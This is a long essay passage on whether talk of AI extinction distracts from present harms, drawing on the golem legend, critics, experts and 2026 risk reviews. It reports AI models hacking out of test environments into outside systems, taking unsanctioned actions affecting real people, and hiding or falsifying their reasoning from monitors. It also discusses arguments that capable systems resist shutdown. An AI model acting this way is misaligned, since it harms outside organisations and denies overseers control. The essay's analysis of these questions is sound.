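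Harari's examples do not include the golem, but the Prague legend has the same weakness. One rabbi makes the creature, forgets one slip of paper and corrects the mistake himself. He has no investors or competitors. A reader who took the story as a guide to AI would ask whether the head of a company is wise and responsible, but might not ask how competition affects a company even when its head is both. The story misdescribes the problem, which can affect thinking about immediate harms as much as thinking about extinction. Somebody who blames a single programmer for a biased hiring system makes the same mistake. The objection applies less to some versions, because the medieval recipe forbids anyone to work alone and Rosenberg's golem can retire only when a king changes the law.

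The extinction warnings of September 2026 brought the golem back into the press. On 26 September the Hungarian daily *Népszava* published Zsuzsa Szentgyörgyi's opinion article *Megállítható-e a Gólem?* ("Can the Golem Be Stopped?"). Szentgyörgyi reports that leading scientists and company heads are alarmed by AI systems that cooperate with one another and might escape human control, and that some of them foresee a takeover within a few years. Near the end she tells the rampage version of the Prague legend and adds a motive. Her forgotten golem takes pleasure in destruction, which Arnold's obedient servant did not.

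The article also discusses nearer problems, including the electricity and cooling water that data centres need, the jobs that AI may change or abolish, and military drones. Here the golem appeared alongside immediate harms rather than instead of them, although a single opinion piece cannot show what the press as a whole did. To explain why nobody stops the development of AI, Szentgyörgyi needed a second story, Karel Čapek's novel *War with the Newts* (1936). In it, people go on breeding and employing intelligent salamanders because it is profitable, despite repeated warnings, until the salamanders threaten humanity.

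## The argument that stories of doom draw attention from present harms

Szentgyörgyi's article had room for the golem, cooling water and jobs at the same time. Critics of extinction talk think there is usually less room than that. Few of them set out their reasoning in full, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. People, newspapers and governments have limited attention for AI.
2. Stories of doom capture much of it.
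3. The danger in those stories is less pressing than immediate harms.
4. Without the stories, that attention would have gone to immediate harms.

If all four premises are true, stories of doom take attention from more pressing risks. Without the premise about which risks are more pressing, it still follows that the stories take attention from present harms, but not that anything is wrong with that.

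Critics seldom defend the last premise, and it is the hardest to support. Suppose a television programme interviews somebody about extinction for ten minutes. Without that guest, the producers might have covered a flood or an election instead. If a tenth of the replacement would have concerned immediate harms from AI, the interview displaced one minute of coverage of those harms. If the guest also spent two minutes on deepfakes, that coverage increased by one minute overall. The loss comes close to ten minutes only when the time was already set aside for AI, as in a parliamentary inquiry on the subject.

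### From 2016 to the *Nature* editorial

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early version of the argument in *Nature* in 2016, writing that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. A trade-off is fairly plausible for researchers, since their time is limited.

Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient prompted a different version of the argument. In *Intelligence is dead*, Afina (2022) argued that exaggerated accounts of AI set the threshold for concern too high, so that ordinary systems escape scrutiny. She gave the example of China, which has said that "lethal autonomous weapons systems" should mean only fully autonomous ones. Less autonomous programs that carry out mass surveillance or inform decisions to kill then fall below the threshold. Afina also thought that talk of humanlike machines led policymakers to debate the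 legal responsibility of robots when they should have discussed the criminal responsibility of developers after a fatal accident.

This argument is mostly that the stories misdescribe the danger, and it does not assume that attention is limited. A defence ministry with unlimited staff could still overlook a targeting program because nobody there thought of it as a killer robot.

The argument became common in 2023. In May, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, spoke about the technology's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked for attention to today's problems. The extinction statement followed at the end of the month. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as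 important, and that other risks were more pressing. A pandemic was still under way, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. The essay also argued that if the company heads who signed really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody, they should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything to governments. If they did not think so, it argued, the danger was not urgent.

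In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial that the AI Now Institute later excerpted under the same title. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editors added that an arms race in AI-powered weapons had already begun and could itself end in catastrophe. They also argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves out other communities. They quoted Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, who said that letters by industry leaders draw boundaries around "who counts as an expert".

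The editors proposed inviting researchers who study AI's harms, and people from communities at risk of them, to consultations such as the British summit planned for 2023. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, which quotes this proposal in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), complained that the editorial dismissed the risk from AGI without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that people can worry about two things at once.

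That objection doesn't answer either of *Nature*'s charges. Extinction talk could speed up an arms race, or keep tenants and benefit claimants out of a summit, even if nobody worried any less about biased algorithms. The charge about exclusion is stronger because anybody can check a summit's guest list. The charge about competition needs evidence that extinction talk added to the commercial and military reasons governments already had for wanting AI.

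### Hanna and Bender

Alex Hanna, a researcher on the labour behind AI data, and Emily Bender made the fullest case of 2023 for this argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They began with harms that had already occurred, including wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also included harm to the people whose work supports the products, such as gig workers who label toxic material, a task that is repetitive and often traumatic.

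According to Hanna and Bender, corporate laboratories publish research that cannot be reproduced, and people who fear extinction cite it, which draws regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Their examples included a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4. They also cited OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, which outsiders could not test because OpenAI would not describe the data. When executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023, they made voluntary commitments about the most significant sources of risk. Hanna and Bender called these commitments toothless, and thought the wording hinted at an apocalypse when it should have emphasised real harms.

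The complaint about secrecy was fair, and so is most of the list of harms. But Hanna and Bender gave little reason to think the feared danger was remote, other than their view that language models cannot reason. They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers to questions. That view is no longer tenable. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Such a model may still be harmless, but critics now need a different reason to think so. The harms on the list do not depend on the model being weak, since a landlord can also use a strong model to reject tenants unfairly.

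### How frightening stories capture attention

Later critics tried to explain why doom attracts so much attention. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024) argues that catastrophising "sells too well", and that misinformation, privacy hazards and the loss of creative work look trifling next to the end of humanity. This claim about contrast could be true even if newspapers had unlimited space, because a reader might finish articles on both subjects and care less about the smaller one. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are direct evidence against this version of the argument. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington summary of a paper by academic ethicists, blames both the people who predict disaster and the reporters who invite those predictions.

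Some frightening stories have spread widely although they were false. *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'* (Olson, 2023) described one from the week of the extinction statement. Several news outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its own operator because he was keeping it from its objective. The attack was then said to have happened only in a simulation, but there had been no simulation either. An Air Force colonel had described a thought experiment as if it were real.

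Yuval Noah Harari told another such story on two American television programmes and in the *New York Times*. He said that GPT-4 could not solve the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a human worker online and pretended to have poor eyesight. One host called the example terrifying. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter cites transcripts of the experiment and calls Harari's version "wildly misleading".

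Both cases offer only anecdotal support for the premise that doom stories capture attention. False stories about immediate harms can spread as well, and neither Olson's case nor Gefter's shows what audiences would otherwise have read or watched. The cases better support the charge of misdescription. Someone who believed the drone story would have looked for a fault in the machine's goals, when the actual fault lay in how a colonel described a hypothetical case and how hastily others repeated it.

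### Lennard and Ball in 2026

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to guess whether they meant it, but wrote that talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing known harms. She thought the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were starting to unite against AI's actual effects, and she cited mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. Her other main example of a neglected subject was the use of AI in war.

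Lennard's point about timing matters more for displacement than for motive. Usually we can't tell what the press would have covered instead of extinction. In September 2026 data centres were a good candidate, since they were already a political issue and reporters were already covering them. If extinction stories ever displaced coverage of an immediate harm, this was a likely time for it. But the timing doesn't show that coverage of data centres fell. A local paper whose readers object to a nearby data centre has good reason to keep reporting on it, whatever Sam Altman says about human extinction.

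Philip Ball, writing on the same day as Lennard, thought that Coxon was sincere, and so was Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Ball mainly blamed journalists. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could happen, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into an outside company. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. In a longer article three weeks later, Ball described Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

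Ball wants urgent legislation on fraud, AI-generated child pornography, copyright and deepfakes. He borrows an idea from the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, that claims about existential risk can obscure such dangers whether or not anyone intends that. Like Lennard, he separates the effect from the motive, which makes the charge easier to test.

His most specific complaint concerns responsibility. The OpenAI model was supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but it found a way into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. News reports widely said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, gives a more mundane account. The engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been watching.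 The linguist Brigitte Nerlich found the same problem in the outside report OpenAI commissioned, which describes the AI agents as having "workstreams" and "coordinators" but doesn't treat the company as the investigator in charge, with norms to follow.

Mitchell's account is closer to Kohn's golem story, in which the rabbi forgets to change the slip, than to the later ones with the uprooted trees. People who hear about an open internet connection may ask for security rules and fines, rather than the research into machine motives they might want if they believed in a rogue machine. Ball is right that this matters, but the incident does not show that loss of control is a fantasy, since one way people could lose control of a capable system is through its operators failing to watch it.

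### Whose disasters count

Another objection is that talk of extinction hides harm in poorer countries. Arthur Gwagwa and Warmhold Mollema, in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that many AI scenarios qualify as the worst case, and that people choose among them based on their own culture's idea of intelligence. A programmer in California may think of a superintelligence that destroys the world while making paper clips. Gwagwa and Mollema describe a less spectacular disaster in which rich countries and their companies define the rights and needs of everyone else.

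They name two harms in particular. Cultural imposition means having to live with rules and systems designed around somebody else's values. Scholars they quote worry, for example, that chatbots presented as female could impose new expectations on women in African communities. Hermeneutical injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, occurs when society lacks a shared understanding of a marginalised group's experience, so its members struggle to explain to others what is happening to them. A model that misses the nuances of a speaker's native language or does not recognise local concepts can contribute to this. Afina adds that heavy use of models trained mostly on English and a few other dominant languages could speed up the loss of indigenous ones, and says researchers have neglected this risk.

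These harms get little space in the debate about extinction, but it is less clear that the debate is why they are neglected. Gwagwa and Mollema want the world to recognise them as significant risks "just like" existential risk, which would add them to the list without removing extinction. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act, a law largely about safety and fundamental rights in present systems, because poorer countries have to comply with rules they did not write. So if European and American politicians stopped discussing extinction and turned to biased hiring software, people in Harare might be no better represented. The objection is strong as a complaint about who chooses which risks are discussed, but that complaint also applies to much of the discussion of immediate harms. Those who defend the focus on extinction can also reply that it would kill poor people too.

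### What the interviewed experts said

The idea that doom stories distract people also has some support from people who study AI. In the summer of 2020, Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed 25 academics from computing, the social sciences, literature and other fields for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. They asked which stories about AI were common, how far these differed from reality, who told them and which were missing. All the academics thought extreme stories, in which AI either solves every problem or ends the world, were unhelpful. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject distracted from other things.

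Stories of doom can also distract from things other than harms. Chubb and colleagues report that talk of superintelligence took attention from AI's opportunities and from critical and diverse voices. Many of the missing stories that academics in the study wanted were about modest benefits, such as improvements in factories, farms and postal services. This is distraction, but it only partly supports the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from bias and surveillance.

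The dominant stories these experts named also fit poorly with that claim. Surveillance and privacy came up first, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example, and some of them mentioned job loss. If they were right about what the public had in mind, two immediate harms were already among the dominant stories.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what a group of insiders believed about public stories, not the stories themselves. They did not interview audiences. Their questions also invited the academics to contrast dominant stories with missing ones, which probably encouraged complaints about the dominant ones. Some of the academics' confidence also reflected what AI could do in 2020. One scientist dismissed the threats to jobs and to humanity as "absolute nonsense", saying that no system could do anything like what most humans can do. The interviews are good evidence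 that the distraction hypothesis was widely held among academics before ChatGPT, but weak evidence that it is true.

### The argument in formal dress

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from an editorial, a blog post and news reports, so that readers could check it step by step. Their version differs from the four premises above:

- Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation; it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus legislative proposals on possible future AI.
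- If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
- Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, they ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

On hype and investment, they accept that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth. They suggest ChatGPT as a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. The point about ChatGPT is good, although a product and a story can both attract investors. The last point is weak because most investors want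 products, and more products in use can cause more immediate harms even if nobody's attention has shifted.

Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too. They think executives owe their prominence to money and power they already had, as tobacco and energy executives did. This explains why policymakers listen to executives, but leaves open whether warnings of extinction increase their influence by making them seem to be the only people who understand the danger. The range of signatories also doesn't resolve the complaint by *Nature*'s editors, which was about technologists as well as executives, because the list includes computer science professors but no welfare claimants.

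The reply about corporate framing relies on two episodes. In February 2024 Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. In July, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements kept employees from reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that companies respond to immediate harms that damage their brands, and that they restrict talk about risk more than they exploit it. But Pichai was answering a scandal that was already public, and a company can silence its employees on particular hazards while its chief executive talks about dangers to humanity in general. Since September 2026 it has also become much harder to doubt that executives talk publicly about future dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also make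 a better reply, that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

Their main legislative example is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his stated reasons was that smaller, specialised models might prove just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These cases show that politicians did not abandon immediate harms. They are weaker evidence on whether catastrophic risks drew attention from those harms, because legislators spent time on the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and nobody knows which other bills they would have written instead. Two American examples are also limited evidence about other parliaments.

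They answer the second premise by doubting that attention is zero-sum. They cite suggestive evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased. But, as with the invented newspaper, interest could have been higher still without that talk.

A more basic problem is that their reconstruction leaves out the most obvious way distraction could happen. An editor with one free reporter might send her to interview Coxon instead of a tenant turned down by screening software. That would displace a story about an immediate harm without involving any investment, executive, corporate strategy or bill, so refuting all four effects would not rule it out. Swoboda and colleagues can therefore say, as they roughly do, that the popular arguments were largely unsupported in 2023 and 2024, but they have not shown that the conclusion is false. One of them, Risto Uuk,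 works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. This gives him a stake in the debate, though it does not make the replies wrong.

### Why a golem frightens people

The psychologist Iris Berent has a different reason for thinking the attention is misplaced. She argued in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, July 2020) that fear of an AI takeover comes from the human mind and not from AI.

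Berent says that people expect objects and persons to move for different reasons. A ball that starts rolling by itself astonishes them, but a man who gets up from the couch and walks to the refrigerator does not, because they assume that his thoughts moved him. Deep down, most people treat mind and matter as separate things. A golem breaks this rule because it is clay that acts as if it had a mind. Talking phones and robot vacuum cleaners break it too, and people find the mixture disturbing. They preserve the rule by deciding that the thing has a mind and a will of its own. Then they mistake their own fear for a sign of menace and come to see the servant as a rebel.

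The history of the golem fits this theory badly. Berent writes that the golem "predictably" rebelled, but in the oldest stories it harms nobody, and even the golem of Chełm crushes its master while obeying him. The Talmud's artificial man was already a mixture of matter and something like mind. If that mixture were enough to make people see a threat, the stories should have included one long before the seventeenth century. Berent also thinks the tendency to see a threat is probably part of human nature, but an academic interviewed by Chubb and colleagues said that people in Japan do not share the Western fear of robots. This is only one expert's remark, but it suggests that culture is at least part of the explanation.

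Even if Berent is right, her theory explains only why people are afraid, and a fear with a disreputable origin can still be accurate. Many people recoil from a snake before they know what kind it is. They can't tell from the reflex whether that snake is venomous, but some snakes are. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief must be false because of where it came from. Berent avoids this mistake, saying outright that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible.

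The origin of a fear affects how much the fear counts as evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5% and then learns that most people dread one. If people would dread it just as much whether or not it was likely, their dread isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 5%. But if the 5% was itself based on unease about talking machines, the person should discard it and make a new estimate from other evidence, such as how models behave in tests.

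Berent's own evidence on that point is now badly out of date. She thought doomsday was "nowhere in sight" because Apple's assistant Siri listed McDonald's restaurants when asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's, and because AI could fail to recognise a baby on a motorway. These were reasonable observations in 2020. Without them, the essay has a theory of why people might fear AI too much but no current reason to believe that they do. Her conclusion that attending to improbable scenarios risks neglecting pressing and preventable problems depends on the scenarios being improbable, which psychology cannot establish.

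### Is loss of control still in the future?

The case for the premise that the danger in doom stories is less pressing than present harms has changed more since 2023 than the case for the other three premises. In 2023, a critic could say that loss of control existed only in thought experiments. By early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was assessing the risk from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

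In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. This independent assessment supports critics who judged in July 2026 that deepfakes were more likely than rogue AI to do serious damage that month.

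Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the Chełm story's terms, the rabbi could still reach the golem's forehead, but nobody had shown that he was tracking its height. The review was relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusion changed during its review.

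A rating based on models' limited ability holds only while those limits remain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, concerns the automation of AI research, which could remove those limits faster. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

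Later that month, Mills reported on unreleased models. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders expected a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

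Anonymous fears are poor evidence about extinction. Ball's warning that people in the industry are not gurus applies here, since an engineer at Anthropic has no special method for calculating the odds that humanity survives. But the engineer is a much better witness than Ball or Hinton on whether a model evaded its monitors last week. Still, outsiders cannot examine the test results that Mills's sources described.

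Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which a model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs. Human mistakes contributed, as they did at OpenAI. In the first four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

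Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The OpenAI case does not meet the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since in Mitchell's account people only needed to switch the model off. Apollo Research's graded scheme allows for smaller failures. Under such a scheme, loss of control already happens on a small scale, and its victims include companies that had nothing to do with the test. That makes it an immediate harm as well as the subject of doom stories, so critics who want attention for immediate harms have reason to include it.

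Extinction remains a forecast, while fraud and deepfakes are certain, and nothing in the record of 2026 changes that. The critics' premise that present harms are more pressing still holds if "pressing" means likely to hurt somebody this year. But it is much weaker than it was if the word means that work has to begin now, because the models are improving while insiders still disagree about whether they can be controlled.

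In 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* tested whether company heads believed their own warnings by asking whether they would stop building AI. That dilemma has also become sharper. Some employees now say that training should stop, as people who believed the warnings would be expected to. Their employers have called for a slower pace but continue to build more capable models. This inconsistency is a reason to question the executives' conduct, but it doesn't make the models any easier to control.

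## Promises of salvation and the charge that both kinds of story serve AI companies

The executives who warn that AI could wipe out humanity also promise that it will end disease and poverty, sometimes in the same essay. Such promises can distract people even from harms they know about, by making those harms seem acceptable. A county councillor may know exactly how much water a planned data centre will use and still vote for it because a cure for cancer seems worth the water.

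The councillor weighs the water against the whole cure, but one data centre among thousands might bring the cure forward by only a few hours, if at all. A country can also accept some uses of AI and refuse others. A government can encourage the use of AI to design drugs while restricting landlords' use of it to screen tenants, because drug design does not depend on tenant screening.

Present harms may still be worth accepting if the benefit is large enough. Infectious diseases kill millions of people every year, and if AI were about to prevent most of those deaths, a country that delayed it for years over electricity bills would be making a terrible mistake. So the hopeful story distracts only if it overstates how large the benefit will be or how soon it will come, or if people accept harms that aren't necessary to get it.

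### What the company heads promised

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made one of the most detailed promises. He denied being a pessimist and called AI's risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his central prediction, that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10. According to McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, the expected results include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. The 5 to 10 years begin only once what Amodei calls powerful AI exists, so the prediction cannot be proved wrong before then.

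Anyone who accepts this offer also accepts that companies will keep building more powerful systems, because Amodei treats the risks as problems to overcome rather than reasons to stop. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also says he wanted to describe the benefits because he thinks fear motivates people, but they also need hope to rise above their squabbles.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a broader promise in 2025, which Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then "theoretically have anything else". The public would have to accept that data centres use a lot of electricity now in the expectation of plenty later, but households whose bills rise in 2026 have no claim to that future energy. Altman mentions good governance only in brackets,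 although it would decide who benefits from any abundance.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) quotes two more of Altman's promises: that AI will "fix" the climate crisis, and that it will bring "universal extreme wealth for everybody". Jones answers that AI is making the climate crisis worse. Even if the promised fix arrives, people would have to live with the extra warming from the carbon dioxide that accumulates in the meantime. The promise of wealth is harder to assess, but someone who loses a job to AI this year would have to accept the loss in return for a share of future riches that no law guarantees.

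Jones also recalls that Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and that Elon Musk predicted fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the dates company heads give, but not to assume that AI will disappoint. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that models could hardly program four years earlier and had since come to write most of the leading AI companies' software.

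### Lanier's translators

Promises about the future also affect how much people trust the software they already have. Suppose a hospital manager has read that AI will soon outperform every doctor, and buys a program that looks for fractures in X-rays. If the manager assumes this program is already that good, the hospital may not measure how many fractures the program misses.

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier (2014) described a milder case. He observed that Netflix had few films to stream and that its recommendations kept viewers from noticing. Viewers accepted the recommendations as intelligent because they had nothing to compare them with. Once most viewers have followed the recommendations, the company cannot tell from their choices whether the program has learned their taste or shaped it. The hospital, however, can make a comparison by asking radiologists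 to read the same X-rays, but it will do so only if somebody thinks it necessary.

Lanier's main example was translation. For three decades researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that a computer could translate by matching new text, phrase by phrase, to an enormous collection of human translations. Slang and current events change daily, so such a system needs new examples every day. Companies took them from millions of translators without their knowledge or any compensation, while the translators' pay and prospects declined.

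Lanier rejected the common comparison of such workers to the makers of buggy whips, whom the motor car made unnecessary, because the program still needed the translators. He thought the myth of a thinking machine hid them. If a company presents its service as a creature with a name and a face, customers assume that the creature does the translating, and nobody asks whom to pay. He compared this to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when they are building it for an elite. He also did not regard free online services as fair payment, because nobody can save them up for a month of illness.

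This is misdescription, and it works equally well whether the creature saves the world or destroys it. Lanier did not accuse anyone of planning it. He liked the people who had grown rich in this economy and said he was probably one of them.

Lanier applied similar reasoning to extinction. His example was cheap, 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people. Teenagers, terrorists or an AI system might send them out. Lanier thought it hardly mattered which, because the danger lay in what he called the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Societies need some way to stop such devices from doing harm, whoever or whatever directs them. In his view, technologists lost themselves in fantasies about AI because they did not want to face that political problem.

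### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied in the online discussion that followed Lanier's talk. He found many arguments about dangerous AI unconvincing but thought critics were ignoring the better ones. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quotes him as writing that nobody has to prove AI will end the world, and that "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" is enough.

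Russell's own argument, which the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted, assumes only a machine that is good at choosing actions that score highly on an objective people have given it. The machine need not be conscious or godlike. Human values are very hard to write down, so the objective will probably leave something out. If the objective depends on only some of the things the machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes.

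A delivery company, for instance, might use a program to set its drivers' hours and score it only on the number of parcels delivered per day. If every extra hour adds a few parcels, the program will make the hours as long as it can, because tiredness doesn't affect the score until a driver crashes. Wiener made the same point, without algebra, about machines that follow instructions literally. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help with its task.

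This answers the accusation of mysticism but not Lanier's economic complaint about the translators. A machine can be dangerous and also depend on unpaid work, so that complaint stands whether or not Russell is right about the danger. Lanier and Russell do disagree about the drones. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, Russell lists armies of robots among the common misconceptions, because an internet connection is more than enough to affect humanity, just as humans do with words.

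The incidents of 2026 partly support both of them. The accidental route to the internet that let OpenAI's model reach Hugging Face was an actuator in Lanier's sense, and closing it would have prevented the break-in whatever the model was pursuing. But no government can restrict the internet the way it might restrict printers that make killer drones. Lanier also relied on the fact that no AI system in 2014 could run an attack by itself, which is no longer true of attacks on computers.

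### Is AGI a myth?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a similar complaint about AGI. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He considers it an unscientific myth behind both the hopes and the fears. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that the same fuzzy concept underlies both the futurist Ray Kurzweil's hopes for superhuman machines and fellow futurist Eliezer Yudkowsky's dread of them. If the concept is empty, governments are preparing for something that will never come.

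The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version of Mueller's argument, in which he finds three connected fallacies about general intelligence, human-like motives and the power that intelligence brings.

Mueller thinks the idea of a machine with general intelligence like a person's is fundamentally flawed. By December 2026 that view is hard to defend in any ordinary sense of "general", because the same family of models writes software and has proved the Riemann hypothesis. It is still doubtful whether there is a single threshold called AGI. A model with both abilities may still be no help to a plumber working under a sink, and people will disagree about how much each ability should count.

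Mueller's objection is still useful for policy. If a ministry plans to act only when AGI arrives, people can always dispute whether it has arrived, while systems that nobody calls AGI break into companies. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* similarly argues that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% of the experts preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The poll is evidence of what researchers want their field to aim at, not that AGI is impossible.

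Mueller uses "anthropomorphism" to mean crediting machines with human-like goals, desires and a wish to survive. Richard Seymour makes the same objection in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that what researchers call its goal is only a regularity in its output, which cannot cause anything. An essay on the website OpenMind gives the standard answer, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that an entity needs no instinct to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve its objectives if it is dead.

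The thermostat is a weak comparison for the models of 2026. A model that meets an obstacle often tries something else, whereas a thermostat does not look for another way to heat the room when somebody turns off the boiler. In the British test that Anthropic described, a model's unsanctioned actions affected real people, and whether the model had goals or only behaved as if it did made no difference to them. However, breaking into a company during a test is different from resisting being switched off. Omohundro argued that a machine that pursues an objective consistently will resist, and only experiments can show how consistently language models do so. Mueller's warning still applies to reporters who write that a model has "gone rogue".

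The last fallacy he identifies is the belief that superior calculating intelligence must bring enormous power. This is a fair point, since proving the Riemann hypothesis did not give a model control of any factory. But much of the world runs on software, where the ability to find a flaw is already a kind of power. The objection also weakens the hopes for AI more than the fears. A new drug must be tested in patients, and no amount of intelligence will make a five-year follow-up take a month, whereas someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers needs only one unguarded way in.

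### Extinction as advertising

Companies have an obvious reason to spread the hopeful story. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of transformative effects on society as central to their "sales pitch for investment". Their reason for spreading the frightening story is less obvious, since companies do not usually advertise the dangers of their products. Seymour's explanation is "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A machine that could kill everybody must be extraordinarily powerful, and that power appeals to investors. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argues that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress potential investors.

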